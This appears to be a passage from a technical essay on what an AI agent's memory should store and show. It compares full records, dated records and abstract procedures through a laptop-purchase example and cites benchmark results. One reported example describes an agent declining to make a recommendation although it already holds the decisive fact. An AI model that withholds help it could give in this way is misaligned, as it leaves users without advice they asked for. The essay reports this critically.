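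Leaving a value out of a record can still be useful. An agent that has to state a price in its order must find one if the record doesn't include it, but may not look for the current price if it sees £900 there. This doesn't work for authority, because an order form doesn't require a valid spending limit and an agent that receives no limit can forget to check. Some capable models rarely checked for revoked approvals even when they had a tool for doing so. The program that places the order therefore has to enforce the limit, whatever the record contains.

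Removing outdated information also doesn't ensure that an agent uses what remains. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a user who once relied on a set of connected devices now borrows whichever tablet is available. The memory system correctly retires the old fact and retrieves the new one. The user then asks whether to buy a $150 software licence tied to a single machine. The agent declines to recommend anything because it lacks details about the software and the user's finances, even though it already has the most important fact, that the user keeps changing machines.

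### Matching cases and treating them alike

Reasoning stored without the facts of its case is hard to match to a new one. A search for "40 laptops" may not find a rule about meeting deadlines. The store can solve this by keeping the case facts in a search index that the agent doesn't see. But the agent also needs some description of the original case to judge whether the reasoning applies. Conditions of use, as in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, supply part of that description, but their quality depends on how well the writer guessed which facts mattered.

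The strongest argument for keeping outcomes is fairness. Suppose a shop's policy leaves some refunds to discretion, and two customers have the same complaint about the same game after playing it for three hours. If past records supply only reasoning, such as a procedure for weighing the complaint against the playing time, the agent could refund one customer and refuse the other. Stegeman wants the agent to retrieve the first decision so that the second customer gets the same answer.

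A developer could provide it without showing the agent individual outcomes. A program could count the decisions in matching cases, as in the work on online communities, or a manager could turn repeated decisions into a written rule. Either method would make the role of precedent explicit. Purchases usually need less of this, because S has no claim to an order just because it won the last one.

### Evidence for storing reasoning

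ReasoningBank is the best-known system that stores reasoning instead of full histories. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that judges whether it succeeded at a task, draws general strategies from its successes and failures, and retrieves those strategies for later tasks. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* describes a comparison of this system with no memory, a memory of full trajectories, and a memory of workflows. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and did web tasks and software repairs.

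*ReasoningBank* reports in its abstract that its method consistently did better than memories of raw trajectories or of successful routines. Paper Notes' *ReasoningBank*, a secondary summary, gives a relative improvement of up to 34.2% and a 16% reduction in steps. At most, that improvement would raise a success rate of 40% to about 54%. The summary attributes it to an approach that also includes extra attempts at each task, so stored reasoning may not account for all of it.

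These results support storing strategies for tasks such as finding a page or fixing a bug. But the comparison didn't test whether an agent would act on an old approval, which is the danger that motivates the proposal.

*GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) keeps the outcomes of precedents and adds reasons. Its system predicts the charge in Chinese criminal cases. It retrieves similar cases with their facts, the correct charge, and an explanation of why that charge fits and similar charges don't. The table shows the system's accuracy with the model QwQ-32B. The difficult charges are rare or easy to confuse with others.

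| What the model used | All charges | Difficult charges |
|---|---|---|
| The new case alone | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Five precedents with facts and charges | 89.4% | 84.6% |
| GLARE | 89.7% | 90.7% |

Removing the precedents from GLARE lowered its accuracy across all charges from 89.7% to 80.0%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning in the precedents helps, but the change also removed the precedents' facts and charges. Precedents without reasons did almost as well as GLARE on the full set. GLARE's six-point advantage on difficult charges is more promising, but GLARE also considers additional charges and searches for legal information, and either could explain the advantage.

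A language model wrote GLARE's explanations after seeing the correct charge, so they aren't the courts' own reasons. An agent's records could have the same problem, because a convincing reason that a model writes after the purchase may not be why the agent bought from S. If so, the next agent would inherit a rule that the first agent didn't use.

The benefit of a reasoning structure may also depend on the model. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 87 patterns of AI risk and asked which ones applied to the systems of ten property businesses. In one version, the models had to check each pattern's conditions against the case, trace how harm could follow, and adjust for the circumstances. Grok's top ten risks included 53% of an expert's top five without these steps and 83% with them. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 50%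 to 45%. In all 30 of its runs, DeepSeek R1 ran out of space before giving a usable answer.

The expert was also the study's lead author, who chose the five risks for each case before seeing any model's answers. The researchers wrote the steps, so the study doesn't show that steps drawn from old records would work as well. Still, a developer who tests a procedure on one model can't assume it will help the next.

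### Errors that return through stored rules

An agent that stores its own conclusions can make an error last longer. Wang and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call "error reproduction", in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose a model stores the rule "S is the best supplier for laptops" based on the March purchase, and the agent follows it and orders from S several more times. Someone notices the mistake and deletes the rule, but the records of those orders remain. When the model next searches the records for patterns, it finds a long series of orders from S and may write the same rule again.

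The risk that a harmful rule leads the system to store another one is the product of three probabilities, $q\alpha\eta$. Here $q$ is the chance that the model draws a new rule from records made with a harmful rule in the context, $\alpha$ is the chance that such a rule is also harmful, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system then stores it. Filtering new rules can lower $\eta$, and leaving affected records out of the model's input lowers $q$. Deleting the old rule afterwards lowers neither probability for records already in the store.

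The researchers compared four memory designs over ten rounds of practice. The first column of results below is for agents that retrieved full trajectories, the second is for agents that retrieved stored rules and summaries, and the third is for agents that retrieved both. In the fourth design, the store kept only trajectories and their outcomes. A model could use them to write guidance for the current task, and the program discarded that guidance afterwards. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, WebShop of shopping tasks, and ScienceWorld of simple experiments.

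| Model and tasks | Trajectories | Rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
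| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Stored rules drawn from past trajectories did worse than the trajectories themselves in seven of the nine settings. They still did better than no memory in all nine, where the average was about 41%.

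Storing both did best for Gemma on ScienceWorld, by 2.2 points. That lead could be chance, because results for temporary guidance had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. But storing both also beat trajectories alone for Gemma on WebShop. Gemma was the strongest of the three models without memory. A stronger model may be better at noticing when a rule doesn't fit the records beside it, but two results from one model are too few to tell.

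The design with temporary guidance also learned which kind of guidance to write for each task, so its lead doesn't come only from discarding rules. A more direct test compared a version that kept the guidance with one that discarded it. For Llama, discarding it raised success by 28.0 points on ALFWorld and 12.3 points on WebShop. For Qwen, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points.

The evidence for error reproduction is weaker. In most settings, rules descended from harmful ones were more often harmful, by up to 55 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues classed a rule as harmful if tasks where it was retrieved went worse than tasks where it wasn't, so some rules may look harmful only because they are retrieved for harder tasks. They present these figures as an association, not as proof of error reproduction.

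In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of correct and incorrect rules for 30 tasks that involved using apps. Qwen succeeded at 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Good reasoning can therefore help a lot, and checking its quality may be worthwhile. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before the system stored them, success with stored rules on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding screened rules to the design with temporary guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

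These results conflict with the ReasoningBank findings, where stored strategies beat stored trajectories. The two studies used different models and tasks, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* didn't test ReasoningBank. The quality of the rules probably matters too, and a more capable model may write better ones.

The results count against storing only reasoning, but they don't rule out showing the agent only reasoning. One of the prompts for temporary guidance tells the model to keep what transfers to the new task, such as the order of the steps, and to leave out particular objects and places. This is close to the proposal, except that the full record remains in the store. However, the program chose to show the records directly on 18% to 31% of tasks, depending on the setting.

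### What to keep and what to show

An auditor needs much more from a record than the agent does. To judge whether the March purchase was reasonable, the auditor needs to know the price, the limit, the outcome and what the agent could have known at the time. *Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record*, a practitioner's guide, recommends never rewriting an old record. If the company changes its mind in August, it should add a new record that points to the one from March.

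The guide also recommends recording how the agent established its authority. An agent might read the spending limit directly from the finance system, take it from a copy made five minutes earlier, or inherit it from the start of the session. All three could produce the same entry, but they justify different levels of confidence. Each link between decisions should have two dates, one for when the change took effect and one for when it reached the system. Without the second date, an auditor could wrongly blame the March agent for ignoring something that nobody knew until August.

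A system can keep full records without showing them all to the next agent. The software library described in footprintjs' *Causal memory deep-dive* saves a complete snapshot of each run for audits and offers smaller extracts for other purposes. Most applications use an extract of the decisions alone, which can help explain why an agent did something. An agent making a new decision would need a different extract, because a list of old decisions contains the outcomes that might sway it.

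*Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* instead recommends that a decision's history should appear automatically whenever someone retrieves what the decision governs. That makes sense for an engineer who might otherwise undo an old choice without knowing the reason for it. If the reader is an agent about to place an order, the same practice puts an unrequested precedent in its context.

### Four ways to show the March purchase

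A developer who keeps the full record can still choose how much of it the September agent sees. The simplest choice is to show all of it:

> Request: 40 laptops, needed before a trial begins. Only S can deliver in time. S charges £900 each, £36,000 in all. The finance manager's limit is £50,000 for the first quarter. Decision: BUY from S.

This gives the agent the most information and requires no judgement about what matters. It is also the riskiest version, because the September request is nearly a copy of the March one, and in the refund experiments recorded outcomes had the most influence on near-copies. The present tense also makes the March price and limit look current.

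The developer could add dates and mark the record as history:

> This is a historical record from 3 March. The agent bought 40 laptops from S, which charged £900 each that day and was the only supplier that could deliver before a trial. The finance manager had approved spending of up to £50,000 until 31 March. This record does not show current prices or give permission to buy.

The agent can now see whom to ask for a new limit and can tell that a quote of £980 is about 9% above the March price. But the label protects only if the agent heeds it, and in the experiments described earlier, a date on a single value and a warning to ignore an old score both had little effect.

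Instructions attached to a record can have the wrong effect. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) tested several forms of instruction on eight models that had inherited records. When the old record had been withdrawn, two of the forms made Claude Fable 5.1 less likely to act on the current one, by 32 and 36 points. The study describes Fable 5.1 as an exception, and each condition had only 25 runs, but this result is a reason to test such instructions before relying on them.

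A third version omits the outcome:

> The request on 3 March was for 40 laptops, needed before a trial began. Only S could deliver in time, and it charged £900 per laptop. The finance manager's limit was £50,000 until 31 March.

Leaving out the outcome gave some protection in the refund experiments, but it is less useful here because anyone who reads that only S could deliver in time can guess what the agent did. The record also still contains the old price and limit, along with the case facts, which can influence a decision by themselves. Omitting the outcome also loses any consistency it could have provided.

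The last version follows the proposal:

> Use when buying equipment from outside suppliers. Find out when the buyer needs the goods. Ask which suppliers can deliver by then. Look up their current prices. Look up the current spending limit in the finance system. If there is no valid limit for the total, ask the finance manager before ordering.

The September agent can't copy the March price or rely on the March limit, because it sees neither. If it follows the steps, it will find the faster supplier and see that the limit has expired. But it may skip a step, and the procedure may be out of date or leave out something that mattered in March. The agent also can't tell that £980 is higher than the March price or that the March case was urgent.

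The purchasing program can reduce some of these risks by fetching the prices and the limit itself, putting them beside the procedure, and rejecting any order without a valid limit. If a supplier's system is down, the program can show the agent the dated version with the March price for an estimate, while still blocking the order. A person can review the procedure when the purchasing policy changes, and go back to the full record if they find the procedure left something out.
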